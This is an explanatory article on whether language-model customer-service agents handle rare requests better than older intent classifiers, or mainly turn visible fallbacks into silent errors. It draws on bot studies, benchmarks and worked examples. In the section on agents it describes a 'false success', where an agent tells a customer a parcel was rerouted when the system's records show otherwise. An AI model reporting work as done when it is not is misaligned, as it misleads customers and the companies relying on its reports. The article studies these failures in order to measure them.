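# Do General Language Models Handle Rare Requests Better, or Hide Their Failures on Them?

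## What happens to a rare request in an older bot and in a language model?

Customer-service bots answer customers' messages and often carry out tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Much of what customers send is repetitive. A parcel company can expect "where is my parcel?" in a few hundred phrasings every day, and its designers can prepare for that. These common kinds of request make up the head of the traffic. The long tail consists of the many other kinds of request, which are each rare but together account for a noticeable share.

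Older bots relied on hand-written rules, or on a classifier that sorted each message into one of a fixed list of purposes. They often answered unusual messages with "I don't understand". Newer bots run on general language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and usually attempt an answer. Some people think the broad training behind language models has removed most failures on rare requests. Others think it has mainly replaced failures the customer could see with confident errors that nobody notices. Following one request through each kind of system helps show the difference between how often a bot fails and how often anyone notices.

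A customer of a fictional parcel company has arranged for a delivery to go to a neighbour, and now sends a message that nobody at the company planned for: "You're leaving my parcel with Mr Hale at number 14, but he died last week. Can it go somewhere else?"

### Rules, scores and thresholds

A rule-based bot compares the message with patterns that its designers wrote in advance, such as keywords, phrases or templates with gaps, and each pattern has a prepared reply. Here the words "leaving my parcel with" may well fit a pattern for customers who want to set up a neighbour delivery, in which case the bot asks for the neighbour's house number. If no pattern fits, the bot uses its fallback, typically "I don't understand" or a transfer to a person. Nothing in the bot represents death, or the fact that this customer wants the opposite of what the pattern assumes.

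An intent classifier is less literal. Designers list purposes (intents), attach a prepared response or action to each, collect example messages, and train a model to assign any new message to one intent on the list. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for this in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, with 150 intents, from banking to cooking. They gave each intent 100 training examples, about as many as they thought a team on a limited budget could gather. Commercial products often combine both designs. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, Dialogflow, Google's service for building bots, runs grammar rules and a trained matcher on every message at the same time and keeps the better result.

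Dialogflow gives each candidate intent a score from 0 to 1. If the highest score reaches a threshold the designers have set, the bot acts on that intent. Otherwise, the customer gets the fallback.

Suppose the message about Mr Hale scores 0.55 for "deliver to a neighbour" and 0.30 for "change delivery address" (both numbers are invented). The bot's response then depends on the threshold its designers set. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*, a guide from another maker of bot-building software, uses a threshold of 0.7 in its example. At 0.7, neither intent qualifies, and the customer reads, "I'm sorry, I didn't quite understand that. Could you rephrase?" At 0.4, the bot chooses "deliver to a neighbour" and confirms that Mr Hale will take the parcel. This is a false match, in which the classifier assigns the wrong intent with enough confidence for the bot to act on it.

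The threshold is hard to set. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents* advises developers to run the classifier on test messages and compare the scores of right and wrong predictions. It also warns that the score is not a true probability of being right, so a score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance. A test set that designers assemble from messages they thought of will contain few like the one about Mr Hale, so a threshold that works well on common requests may work badly on rare ones.

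The conversation can continue after a fallback. In the longest sequence that Rasa describes, the bot asks the customer to confirm its best guess, then to rephrase, then to confirm again, before it hands over to a person. The classifier may also still have a useful guess when a fallback occurs. AWS's *nluIntentConfidenceThreshold*, a page for developers who use Amazon's bot-building service, Lex, gives an example in which the threshold is 0.80 and three intents score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Lex puts the fallback at the top of the list and keeps the three guesses below it.

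In *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a Lex user describes a test similar to the case of Mr Hale. The bot had one custom intent with one example sentence, "I want my husband's name removed from the policy". The user then typed a longer message explaining that the husband had died and asking for the same change. The right intent scored 0.78, nearly double the default threshold of 0.4, but the bot still sent the fallback. A comment on the post suggested a workaround but didn't explain the failure, so the cause remains unknown, and a bot with a single example sentence is hardly representative. Still, the test shows that a bot can tell a customer "I don't understand" even when it has ranked the right intent highly.

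### The same message in a language-model agent

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that look up or change something in the company's systems. At each step, the model receives the company's written instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, then generates either a message to the customer or a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

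*τ-bench* (2024) tests such agents on retail and airline cases, with a second language model playing the customer. In one case, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The written policy forbids that, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

Designers write a good deal of procedure into the tool descriptions. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) lists those for the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor test. One tool finds a customer's account by email, another finds it by name and zip code, and a third retrieves the customer's details and orders. Several others make changes, and the agent must explain each change and get an explicit yes before using them. Another tool transfers the customer to a person if the customer asks for one or if the policy and the tools offer no solution.

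With tools like these, an agent could handle Mr Hale's parcel well. It would look up the account and the parcel, offer the alternatives, wait for a yes, make the change and confirm it, without anyone having written an intent for cases where a neighbour has died. But it could also fail in a way that the conversation doesn't reveal. One of the retail tools changes a customer's default address. An agent that used it here would change the account but leave the parcel on its way to number 14. If the agent then told the customer that the parcel was going elsewhere, that would be a false success, meaning a report that a task is done when the system's records show it is not.

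The most important difference in mechanism is how the two systems decline a request, whether by saying they cannot answer or act, asking for clarification, or handing over to a person. A classifier bot declines by default when no score reaches the threshold. A language-model agent of this basic design has no such default, and declines only when the model generates a refusal, question or transfer instead of an answer.

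A bot can also combine the old and new designs. AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification* describes a Lex setting that uses "advanced models" either as the main way of recognising intents or only when the standard method's confidence is low. In the second mode, the standard method handles common requests and the advanced models handle many of the rare ones.

### Why pretraining might help

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training. Developers have the model predict each next token in a very large and broad collection of text. After each round of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Nobody labels the text with intents, but writing about deliveries, neighbours and deaths contains many regularities. For example, a dead man cannot take in a parcel, "can it go somewhere else" is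 a request for an alternative, and condolences usually come before logistics. The model predicts better once its parameters capture these regularities. The message about Mr Hale is rare as a whole, but its parts are common. This is the main reason to expect pretraining to help with requests that nobody planned for.

Some classifiers had this advantage too. BERT, the most accurate model on known intents in the tests by Larson and colleagues, had been pretrained by predicting missing words before they trained it on their 150 intents, but it could still choose only from that list. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, isolated the effect of this restriction. They split the same 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained a classifier, a relative of BERT, on the first app alone. It scored exactly 0% on the second app's messages because it could not output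 that app's intents. Claude Haiku, a small language model, scored about 94% on both apps with no preparation except the relevant list of intents in its instructions. The classifier's zero follows from how it works and does not measure how well it processes language, but a company gets the same result when customers start asking for things that are missing from the list.

The benefits of pretraining are uneven because, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the expected adjustment that a fact contributes during training is proportional to how often it occurs in the text. A fact that appears constantly keeps pushing the parameters in the same direction, while one that appears a handful of times gives a few irregular pushes, whose effect later text can overwrite. For such a rare fact, the model can often reduce its prediction error by producing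 whatever fits most similar cases. The paper gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because that is statistically likely, even though this particular person was not one.

### Four kinds of rareness

Whether pretraining can help therefore depends on what exactly is rare about the request.

Some requests are rare only in their wording, because the customer asks for something routine in a way the designers did not foresee. At the Bank of Montreal, whose bot ran on Lex, "freeze", "lock" and "cancel" could all point to one intent about a bank card, but the system treated them as different requests, according to UX Content Collective's *Planning for failure*. When the match score was below about 50%, customers got the fallback even though the bot had a relevant intent. Pretraining should help most with requests like these, because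 such words appear in similar sentences throughout ordinary text.

A rare task is one that nobody prepared for, however plainly the customer states it. An example is redirecting a parcel away from a neighbour who has died. A request that matches nothing the designers built the system to handle is called out-of-scope, and Larson and colleagues regard such requests as inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a bot can do. A language model may interpret the request perfectly and still be unable to carry it out. If no tool can reroute a parcel that is already in the van, the best the model can do is say so and pass the customer to a person.

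The customer might then ask how another country's postal service treats mail addressed to someone who has died. The answer is a rare public fact that few texts state, so a model learns it only weakly, as Badhe and colleagues describe. A search tool may help more than a larger model. Badhe and colleagues instead divide rare knowledge by subject, into linguistic, cultural, specialised and temporal kinds. The temporal kind includes facts that emerged after the training data ended. These are much like the company rules in the next case, because the model cannot recall them and somebody has to supply them.

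A private company rule was never in the training data. Suppose the parcel company returns any parcel worth more than €500 to the depot when the named neighbour cannot sign for it. A model can find that rule in documents the company provides, ask, or guess. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty in a simulated bank with 698 documents and 51 tools that an agent can use only after finding them mentioned in those documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Freezing it would be sensible based on general knowledge, but the bank's rules for that card, together with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it. An agent that skipped the relevant document would wrongly freeze the card, as the customer asked.

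Even complete access to the documents may not be enough. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI systems build a customer-service agent from a business's records, but in some tasks they put some of the requirements only in the instructions of a simulated client. A developer who never asks the client never learns those requirements. Their airline and retail rules came from published tests, which a model might recall from its training data, so they replaced every value in those rules. A good score on a public customer-service test may therefore overstate how well a model handles private rules.

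### Three outcomes

A system may handle a request correctly. It may leave the request unresolved and signal this with a fallback, by declining or with an error message, which is an admitted failure. Or it may give a wrong answer or take a wrong action and present it as right, which is a silent failure. False matches are the silent failures of intent classifiers, and false successes are silent failures of agents. Larson and colleagues illustrate all three outcomes with a personal-finance bot. It recognises a question about an account balance, gives an unrelated reply to a second message outside its list, and answers a third with the fallback.

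A refusal counts as correct if the company's rules require it, as with the basic economy flight, but as a silent failure if it cites a rule the company does not have. Such a failure is serious because the customer has little reason to doubt the refusal. A request also counts as correct if a clarifying question leads to the right result, so each classification should cover the whole request rather than a single message.

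"Silent" also means only that the system does not signal its error. A customer who reports a death and gets a question about house numbers will see at once that something is wrong. A customer who reads that the parcel is on its way to a new address will find out when it fails to arrive, or later. So even if language models do not signal their errors, it does not follow that nobody notices them.

### Two claims, two quantities

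Let c be the share of rare requests that a system handles correctly, and s the share of its failures that are silent. The claim that pretraining has solved most of the problem is about c, while the claim that it has hidden the problem is about s. The share of rare requests that end in silent failure depends on both and equals (1 − c) × s. The share that end in admitted failure is (1 − c) × (1 − s).

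In an invented example, a company sends the same 2,000 rare requests to its old bot and to a new one. The last row of the table describes a more cautious old bot, which sends the fallback in 300 of the cases where the first old bot answered wrongly.

| Invented example | Correct | Admitted failures | Silent failures | c | s | (1 − c) × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 30% | 29% | 20% |
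| New bot | 1,700 | 60 | 240 | 85% | 80% | 12% |
| Cautious old bot | 600 | 1,300 | 100 | 30% | 7% | 5% |

From the first two rows, a critic can truthfully report that the silent share of failures has risen from 29% to 80%, and a defender that the number of silent failures has fallen from 400 to 240. The new bot has fewer failures of both kinds, so on these numbers the company should prefer it, however much it fears silent failures. The critic's figure is still useful because it shows that customers will rarely get a warning when the new bot fails.

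Published figures for factual questions show the same pattern. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 difficult questions without tools and told them to answer only if confident. Their "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, which is close to s (partly correct answers also count in the denominator). GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right with a rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its responses were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its rate was 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. GPT-5 therefore gave far more correct answers than Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

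A year later the comparison runs the other way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of the test, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right, with a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. About 12% of its responses were therefore wrong, out of the 21% that were not correct, so s is roughly 57%. That is more than double Haiku's rate in 2025, but Fable gave about half as many wrong answers, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. A language model can also have a low s. The lowest in the current edition is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. These results cover only recall of public facts, one of the four kinds of rareness, and the other three need separate evidence.

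The new bot has 240 silent failures, compared with 100 for the cautious old bot, but only 60 admitted failures, compared with 1,300. Which bot is worse depends on how harmful a silent failure is relative to an admitted one. If an admitted failure does 1 unit of harm and a silent failure does k, the total harm is 1,300 + 100k for the cautious old bot and 60 + 240k for the new one. The new bot is worse only if 140k exceeds 1,240, which means a silent failure must do more than about 8.9 times as much harm as an admitted one.

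No single value of k will suit every request, because a wrong answer about opening hours wastes a short walk, while wrongly cancelling an insurance policy can lose someone their house. Larson and colleagues worried more about false matches than needless fallbacks, because a fallback at least prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. But fallbacks can also make users give up on the bot. At the Bank of Montreal, according to UX Content Collective, customers kept getting "I didn't understand" and telephoned the contact centre instead.

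The first old bot failed silently on 20% of requests, so any replacement that gets more than 80% right will fail silently less often, even if it never declines and so all its failures are silent (s = 100%). To guarantee fewer silent failures than the cautious old bot, a replacement must get more than 95% right. The accuracy a language model needs therefore depends heavily on how often the old bot gave wrong answers, which a log of fallbacks does not record.

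## Did older bots really admit their failures?

Older bots admitted only some of their failures, though the worry about language models assumes that they failed openly. In those open failures, customers read "I don't understand", and companies could count the fallbacks and see where the bot was weak. But when an intent classifier gives the wrong intent a high score, the customer gets a well-written answer to a question they did not ask. How often this happens depends partly on where the designers set the score threshold.

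### What the threshold trades

The classifier makes a top guess for every message, and the threshold only determines which guesses the bot acts on. Suppose a company runs 1,000 messages through one classifier and checks every top guess by hand. It finds that 700 are right and 300 are wrong, some of the wrong ones because the message matches nothing on the list. Right guesses tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The table shows what the bot would do with these guesses at three thresholds.

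| Threshold (invented example) | Correct answers | False matches | Fallbacks | Fallbacks despite a right guess | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 680 | 180 | 140 | 20 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 90 | 310 | 100 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 450 | 30 | 520 | 250 | 5% |

Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 prevents 90 false matches but loses 80 correct answers. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents only 60 more false matches and loses another 150 correct answers.

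Whether that is worth it depends on k, the number of times more harmful a silent failure is than an admitted one. If a guess has probability p of being right, acting on it does an expected harm of (1 − p) × k, while a fallback does 1 unit of harm. The bot should therefore act only when p is above 1 − 1/k, which is 50% if a wrong answer is twice as bad as a fallback and 90% if it is ten times as bad. But designers rarely know p, especially for rare messages.

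The first setting has six times as many false matches as the third, but a manager who sees only the fallback rates of 14%, 31% and 52% might well conclude that the first is the best. In the log, a false match looks just like a success, with a recognised intent and a score above the threshold.

LeadDesk, a company that sells bot software, tells its customers that finding false matches "has to be a manual process", because a bot that could spot a bad match would not have made it. LeadDesk's analytics page shows a percentage of false matches, but it counts only those that staff have marked by hand, so a company that never reads its conversations will see zero.

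Automatic analysis helps only indirectly. In *Towards Designing a Conversation Mining System for Customer Service Chatbots*, Schloß, Gnewuch and Maedche (2022) explored 91,678 conversations from 40 bots in the energy industry to build software that finds failed conversations. They don't break down errors by type, but they explain that software can easily filter out messages with low scores, whereas wrong matches and out-of-scope requests require a human reader. Their design therefore relies on signs of trouble later in the conversation, such as a customer repeating a message, breaking off or demanding a person. Those signs can reveal a false match that annoyed the customer, but are unlikely to reveal one that the customer believed.

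### What people found when they read the dialogues

Telenor, a Norwegian telecom company, launched a bot called Telmi in early 2019, and within months it could recognise about 2,100 intents. *Improving Conversations* (Kvale, Sell and colleagues, 2020) reports on 406 dialogues drawn at random from some 30,000, with three analysts required to agree on how to classify each one. Telmi resolved 24% of them. In another 25%, it offered a human agent straight away, because the customer asked for one or company policy required it. In 14%, it misunderstood first and offered an agent later. In 17%, the customer gave up after a fallback or an irrelevant answer with no link to an agent. The remaining dialogues contained no relevant request (13%) or ended with the customer ignoring a correct answer (7%).

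The 17% figure lumps fallbacks and false matches together. Two examples from Kvale and colleagues show why the difference matters. One customer asked how an order was going, and Telmi, which failed to recognise the order number, replied "I am fine". Another complained that their messages were not getting through. Telmi sent troubleshooting advice for a Telenor service called My Messages, and the customer left. The first mistake is obvious, but the second looks like competent help, and nobody can tell from the log whether the customer believed it.

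Analysts at a financial company whose bot could recognise several thousand intents separated the two kinds of failure. They read 678 randomly sampled dialogues from one week of November 2019 and coded the bot's reply to each customer's first request. The reply was relevant in 66% of cases and a false match in 23%. In 6% the bot fell back despite having the right intent, and the other 5% of requests were out of scope, which usually led to a fallback too. False matches, which are silent failures, made up about two thirds of the bot's failures and were almost four times as common as needless fallbacks.

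*Conversational Repair in Chatbots for Customer Service* (Følstad and Taylor, 2020) studied a second bot, at the Norwegian bank SpareBank 1 SR-Bank, before and after a design change. The full analysis covered 700 dialogues from the week before the change and 700 from the week after. Before the change, 57% of replies were relevant, 28% were false matches, and 12% of requests were out of scope. Again, about two thirds of the failures were silent.

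A Taiwanese bank's bot, which used IBM's Watson software to recognise intents, did somewhat better in 2017. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17,136 exchanges, each made up of one customer input and one reply. Only 9% of exchanges failed to move the conversation forward, but most inputs were button clicks, which almost never went wrong. When customers typed their own words, 25% failed. The bot chose the wrong intent in about 47% of all failures and recognised no intent in the other 53%. Li and colleagues had first removed requests outside the bank's services, so these figures leave out the messages most likely to be falsely matched to an intent.

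| Bot and year | Relevant reply | False match | Other failures | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, 2019 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 68% |
| SR-Bank before the change, 2019 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 65% |
| Taiwanese bank, typed messages, 2017 | 75% | about 12% | about 13% | about 47% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares and counts every out-of-scope request as an admitted failure. If the bots answered some of those requests with irrelevant text, the silent share was higher than shown.

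Counting only fallbacks gives a very different impression. For *Analyzing Patterns of Conversational Breakdown in Human-Chatbot Customer Service Conversations* (2025), Braggaar, Kunneman and van Miltenburg searched a year of conversations with a Dutch public-transport bot for its two standard "I don't understand" messages. Of 108,141 conversations, 9,591 (about 9%) contained at least one. They did not count false matches, and note that only manual inspection can show whether the bot understood the other messages.

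Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, had already read 100 conversations from what appears to be the same bot, and found a breakdown in 69. This figure is not directly comparable with the 9%, because the smaller sample left out very short conversations and its breakdowns include many cases in which the bot passed the customer to an employee. Of the 117 attempts at repair, 57 were these handovers, 31 were requests to repeat or rephrase, and 13 were answers based on the bot's best guess. Still, the 9% alone would give a company a poor idea of how its conversations went.

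### The rare requests in these samples

All these figures cover traffic as a whole, so they are limited evidence about rare requests. Even manual reading has mostly measured errors on common ones. Telenor found that 27 of Telmi's intents, or 1%, accounted for 34% of its conversations. At that ratio, a sample of 406 dialogues would include fewer than 300 for the other two thousand or so intents. SR-Bank's sample covered more than 400 intents, but only 18 came up often enough for the analysts to examine individually.

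False matches were frequent there too. Five of the most common intents at SR-Bank still had more than 30% false matches after the change. Rare requests may be worse, and the way customers write provides some indirect evidence for this. In the Dutch data, messages that led to a fallback averaged 17 words, against 9 in a comparison group. (The message about Mr Hale has 20.) At SR-Bank, customers who wrote in a more personal style, with greetings and phrases like "can you help me", got relevant replies 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. A preliminary reading of their dialogues suggested that this was partly because their messages were more detailed. People with unusual problems probably write more of these messages because they have more to explain, but none of the studies tested that.

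Many customers did notice that something was wrong, even when the bot didn't say so. At the financial company, those who got a false match often carried on and rephrased their request. The company could easily have overlooked these failures, since its fallback count would not have included them.

### The opposite setting at the Bank of Montreal

The Bank of Montreal launched its bot in late 2023, and it served 760,000 users in its first year. In an account published by UX Content Collective, the designer who led the work on the bot's accuracy reported that close to half of customers got the fallback message with the threshold at about 50%. The message repeated the same advice to rephrase and the same generic buttons. It offered no way to reach a person unless the customer specifically asked about contacting a branch, because the bank wanted fewer people to reach its staff.

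This bot admitted a great many failures. Some, like the requests to "freeze" a card, were failures only because of the threshold, and it is unclear how many silent failures the bank avoided by using it. The designer reports that the bot misclassified more than half of conversations, but that figure appears to include both messages it assigned the wrong intent and messages it did not classify at all.

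A bot's threshold alone does not show how cautious the bot is, because different classifiers do not score on a common scale. A threshold of 50% is therefore not necessarily less strict than the 0.7 in Rasa's example. The only way to find out is to check which requests score above and below the threshold.

The Bank of Montreal kept the fallback but added the closest-matching options to it, so that a customer with a low-scoring request could pick the right one. SR-Bank had made almost the same change for the opposite reason, to replace wrong answers rather than empty fallbacks. Its old bot had often answered even when its confidence was low, while the new version said that it was unsure and suggested alternatives. Both banks had found that a bot can offer its best guess as an option instead of acting on it or discarding it.

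### How much was a matter of choice?

SR-Bank's change is close to an experiment on this question. From one week to the next, false matches fell from 28% of replies to 14%, while the share of relevant replies stayed about the same. The share of failures that the bot didn't admit therefore fell from about two thirds to about one third. The bot had not become noticeably better at understanding people, so its designers could have made it admit more failures earlier.

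Customers gained less than one might expect from those numbers. They probably got help they could use in 30% of dialogues before the change and 29% after it. Dialogues in which the bot offered no help fell from 25% to 21%, a difference small enough to be chance. Customers may already have been recovering from false matches by rephrasing. It may also be that "I'm not sure" didn't help them when the bot failed to offer the right option. This is a reason not to treat every silent failure as a disaster, at least when the wrong answer is obviously about something else.

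A company can make a classifier admit more failures by raising its confidence threshold, but this only catches wrong guesses that score low, and wrong guesses often score high. Larson and colleagues built their out-of-scope test messages to measure this weakness. After SR-Bank's change, one reply in seven was still a false match. A higher threshold would presumably have caught some of those, but it would also have withheld more correct answers, as at the Bank of Montreal.

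These baselines come mostly from bots that ran between 2017 and 2021, and newer figures for intent-based bots are hard to reconcile. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2023) reports that replies were relevant in 68% of cases across 2,663 dialogues from six Norwegian municipalities, and that people probably used the help in 66% of dialogues. Braggaar and colleagues, however, cite the National Voice Monitor for 2024, which reports that chatbots in the Netherlands answer only 8% of questions correctly. The gap probably has more to do with what each survey counted as a correct answer than with how good the Norwegian bots were. Neither survey's figures separate false matches from fallbacks.

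A classifier thus made obvious failures possible, and a company could choose to have more or fewer of them. The bots in these studies gave wrong answers to between 12% and 28% of the requests that analysts checked, and a language model has to beat that rate. A replacement that never declined to answer would have to get more than 77% of the same requests right to give fewer wrong answers than the financial company's bot, and more than 86% right to give fewer than SR-Bank's improved bot.

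## Do language models understand rare requests better than intent classifiers?

Language models usually recognise a request better than an intent classifier does when the company has few or no labelled examples of it. With plenty of examples, a trained classifier is about as good and sometimes much better. It is less clear whether language models make fewer silent errors, because they differ greatly in how often they flag requests that match nothing on the company's list of intents.

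Most of the evidence comes from tests that give both kinds of system the same messages and the same list of intents. The language model, like the classifier, only has to choose an intent for each message, and neither system replies to a customer. These tests measure only whether a system understands what someone wants. They leave out rare facts, company rules and tools.

### Four systems on two public tests

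Rodrigues and Vas, who ran the test with two imaginary apps, also compared four systems on two complete public datasets. The simplest system counts words and word pairs and learns which go with which intent. The second finds the most similar training messages and copies their intent. For the third, they trained RoBERTa, the relative of BERT, further on labelled messages. The fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, got the list of intents but no examples.

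ATIS, the older dataset, contains questions about air travel and has 26 intents. About 71% of its 893 test messages ask about flights, so the other intents are much rarer. CLINC150, the dataset Larson and colleagues built, has 150 intents. Its test set has 5,500 messages, including 1,000 that are out of scope.

| System | ATIS accuracy | ATIS macro-F1 | CLINC150 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 95.2% | 68.0 | 80.9% |
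| Most similar examples | 86.2% | 36.8 | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 63.1 | 89.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 42.4 | 88.5% |

On CLINC150, RoBERTa's and Claude's scores were so close that the difference could be chance. On ATIS, Claude scored 11 points lower than a method that only counts words.

The macro-F1 column is more informative about rare requests. An intent's F1 score is high only if the system finds most messages with that intent and rarely assigns that intent to other messages. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all intents, so an intent with three test messages counts as much as the one for flight questions, which has hundreds. Claude scored 42.4 and RoBERTa 63.1, so the language model did badly on the rare intents, where pretraining is supposed to help most.

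Part of the gap comes from the labels. Some ATIS intents are compounds, such as flight plus airfare, and Claude often returned a plausible combination that differed from the official one. A human reader might accept many of those answers. But companies have odd labelling conventions too, and a model without examples has to guess them.

The classifiers' advantage depends on having examples. When Rodrigues and Vas gave the similarity method five examples per intent instead of all of them, its accuracy fell from 86% to 28% on ATIS and from 75% to 64% on CLINC150. Stronger classifiers need few examples. In the original tests by Larson and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on known intents fell only from 96.9% to 96.3% when some intents had as few as 25 examples. An intent that a company sees twice a month may not have even 25. With no examples, a trained classifier fails completely, as in the test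 with the two apps. That classifier did slightly better than Claude on the app it had been trained for, at 97% against 94%.

Rodrigues and Vas also tested garbled wording. They turned 120 messages into synthetic speech, added noise and had software transcribe the result. On clean speech, Claude got 98.3% right and the word-counting method 92.5%. At the highest noise level, where the transcripts had a word error rate of 29%, those figures fell to 92.5% and 80.0%, so Claude's accuracy dropped about half as much. They did not run RoBERTa on these transcripts, so the result doesn't show that a language model handles garbled wording better than a good classifier.

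### How many wrong intents did each system assign?

RoBERTa and Claude made nearly the same number of errors on CLINC150, but of different kinds. Rodrigues and Vas don't count the silent errors, but their published detection rates and F1 scores are enough to calculate them in four steps.

1. RoBERTa flagged 58.1% of the 1,000 out-of-scope messages and Claude 85.6%. RoBERTa therefore missed 419 and Claude 144. A missed message gets an intent from the list, so each miss is a false match.
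2. On the 4,500 in-scope messages, RoBERTa was right 96.0% of the time and Claude 89.2%, which leaves 180 and 486 errors. Each of these is either a wrong intent or a needless "out of scope".
3. The F1 score for out-of-scope messages separates the two. It equals 2 × (messages correctly flagged) ÷ (all messages flagged + 1,000), so the number of all messages flagged is 2 × (messages correctly flagged) ÷ F1 − 1,000. For RoBERTa, with an F1 of 0.730, that gives 1,162 ÷ 0.730 − 1,000 ≈ 592, of which 11 were needless. For Claude, with 0.850, it gives 1,712 ÷ 0.850 − 1,000 ≈ 1,014, of which 158 were needless.
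4. Subtracting the needless flags from the in-scope errors leaves 169 wrong intents for RoBERTa and 328 for Claude.

| CLINC150, 5,500 messages | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, right intent | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| In scope, wrong intent | 169 | 328 |
| In scope, needlessly flagged | 11 | 158 |
| Out of scope, correctly flagged | 581 | 856 |
| Out of scope, given an intent | 419 | 144 |
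| **All false matches** | **588** | **472** |
| **All errors** | **599** | **630** |

The published percentages are rounded to one decimal place, so each total of false matches could be off by about three. The total error counts match the published accuracies of 89.1% and 88.5%, which is some evidence that the reconstruction is right.

Claude made about a fifth fewer false matches overall. It made far fewer on out-of-scope messages but nearly twice as many on messages that had an intent.

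A customer whose message is correctly flagged still gets only a fallback. If those messages count as admitted failures, the RoBERTa bot would act correctly on 79% of the requests and the Claude bot on 73%, while 50% of RoBERTa's failures and 32% of Claude's would be silent. Claude answered less and admitted more, the opposite of what people on both sides of the debate tend to assume about language models. This is probably because its instructions allowed it to answer "out of scope", an option that agents lack by default. An agent might also have helped with some of the 1,000 messages that a fixed list rules out.

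### How common are out-of-scope requests?

Because the two systems fail on different messages, the mix of messages decides which of them has more false matches. Let x be the share of traffic that is out of scope. If the error rates above hold, the share of all requests that end in a false match is

- 0.419x + 0.0376(1 − x) for RoBERTa, and
- 0.144x + 0.0729(1 − x) for Claude.

RoBERTa and Claude make equally many false matches when 0.275x = 0.0353(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 11.4%. RoBERTa makes fewer below that share, and Claude makes fewer above it. Rounding in the published figures could put the break-even share between 11.0% and 11.7%.

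Real bots fall on both sides. Out-of-scope requests made up 5% of the sample at the financial company and 12% at SR-Bank. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that customers sent to three live bots over 15 days. They labeled as out of scope 42% of the messages to a mattress shop's bot, 54% of those to a fitness supplement seller's bot and 72% of those to an online gaming company's bot. These bots had only 21 to 59 intents, and messages in mixed languages or non-Latin script also counted as out of scope, which raises the figures. The table applies the two formulas to some of these shares.

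| Out-of-scope share | RoBERTa, false matches | Claude, false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (financial company) | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 12% (SR-Bank) | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 18% (the CLINC150 test) | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| 42% (mattress shop) | 19.8% | 10.3% |

A company with a long list of well-prepared intents might therefore gain nothing from switching, while one with a short list could halve its false matches. But the error rates come from a tidy dataset and would differ on real traffic, especially for RoBERTa, which had 100 examples of every intent.

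RoBERTa is also not the best intent classifier for detecting out-of-scope requests. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) describe a small classifier built to reject unknown requests. They add artificial out-of-scope cases to its training data by blending the numerical representations of two different intents and by taking unrelated questions from a public dataset. They report F1 scores for out-of-scope requests 8–20% higher than those of earlier methods. To match Claude's 472 false matches, RoBERTa would have to detect about 70% of the out-of-scope messages, rather than its current 58%, without making more errors on the other messages. A specialised classifier might reach that rate.

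### Messages from live bots

CLINC150's messages are cleaner than those a company receives. Crowd workers wrote them, and Larson and colleagues removed duplicates, capital letters and final punctuation. Some of the out-of-scope messages came from workers' mistakes, and workers wrote others on topics they were given from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. One example, "how are my sports teams doing", is short and self-contained. The message about Mr Hale is longer and looks a lot like a request the company does handle. Language models' pretraining data may also have included public test messages, which would inflate their scores.

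Classifiers are less accurate on real messages. Such systems score above 90% on messages written by crowd workers, but on the data from the three live bots, four commercial platforms and a BERT classifier got at most 84% of in-scope messages right. One customer of the mattress shop asked, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" The bot had no intent for that question, but all four platforms assigned it to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode, because it contained the word "deliver".

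*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) later tested seven language models on messages to the same three bots and on three sets of shopping questions. Each model's prompt included the training messages most similar to the one being classified. The results for Mistral 7B, a small model even then, can be compared with those of the 2020 BERT classifier.

| Live bot | Training messages per intent | BERT, right intent | Mistral 7B, right intent | Mistral 7B, out-of-scope detected |
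|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness supplements | 21 | 84% | 86% | 38% |
| Mattresses | 16 | 74% | 84% | 47% |
| Online gaming | 8 | 59% | 69% | 21% |

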